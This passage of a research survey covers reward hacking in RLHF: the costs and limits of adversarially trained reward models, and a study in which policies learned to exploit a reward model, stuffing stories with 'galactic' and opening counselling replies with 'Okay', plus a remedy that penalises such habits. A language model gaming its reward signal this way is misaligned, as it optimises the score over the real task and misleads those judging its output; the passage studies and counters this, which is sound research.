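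The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another. The method also can't find mistakes that both reward models make.

Other work supports retraining. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point, and that a language model judge preferred these policies' answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the evaluator a player. A generator turns correct reasoning steps into subtly wrong ones, the evaluator tries to detect them, and both keep learning.

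But an evaluator that withstands one attack can still fail against the next policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write stories using only a reward model's scores. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In clinical counselling, about 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay".

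In their remedy, another language model reads a sample of answers every five training steps and describes habits that the reward model seems to favour. An answer then loses 0.5 points for each of these habits it shows. On a counselling benchmark, scores peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 when training used the reward model alone, but peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80 with the penalties. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. Policies still learned to exploit the retrained model, and the penalties still improved the results, which suggests that the search for errors has to continue throughout training.
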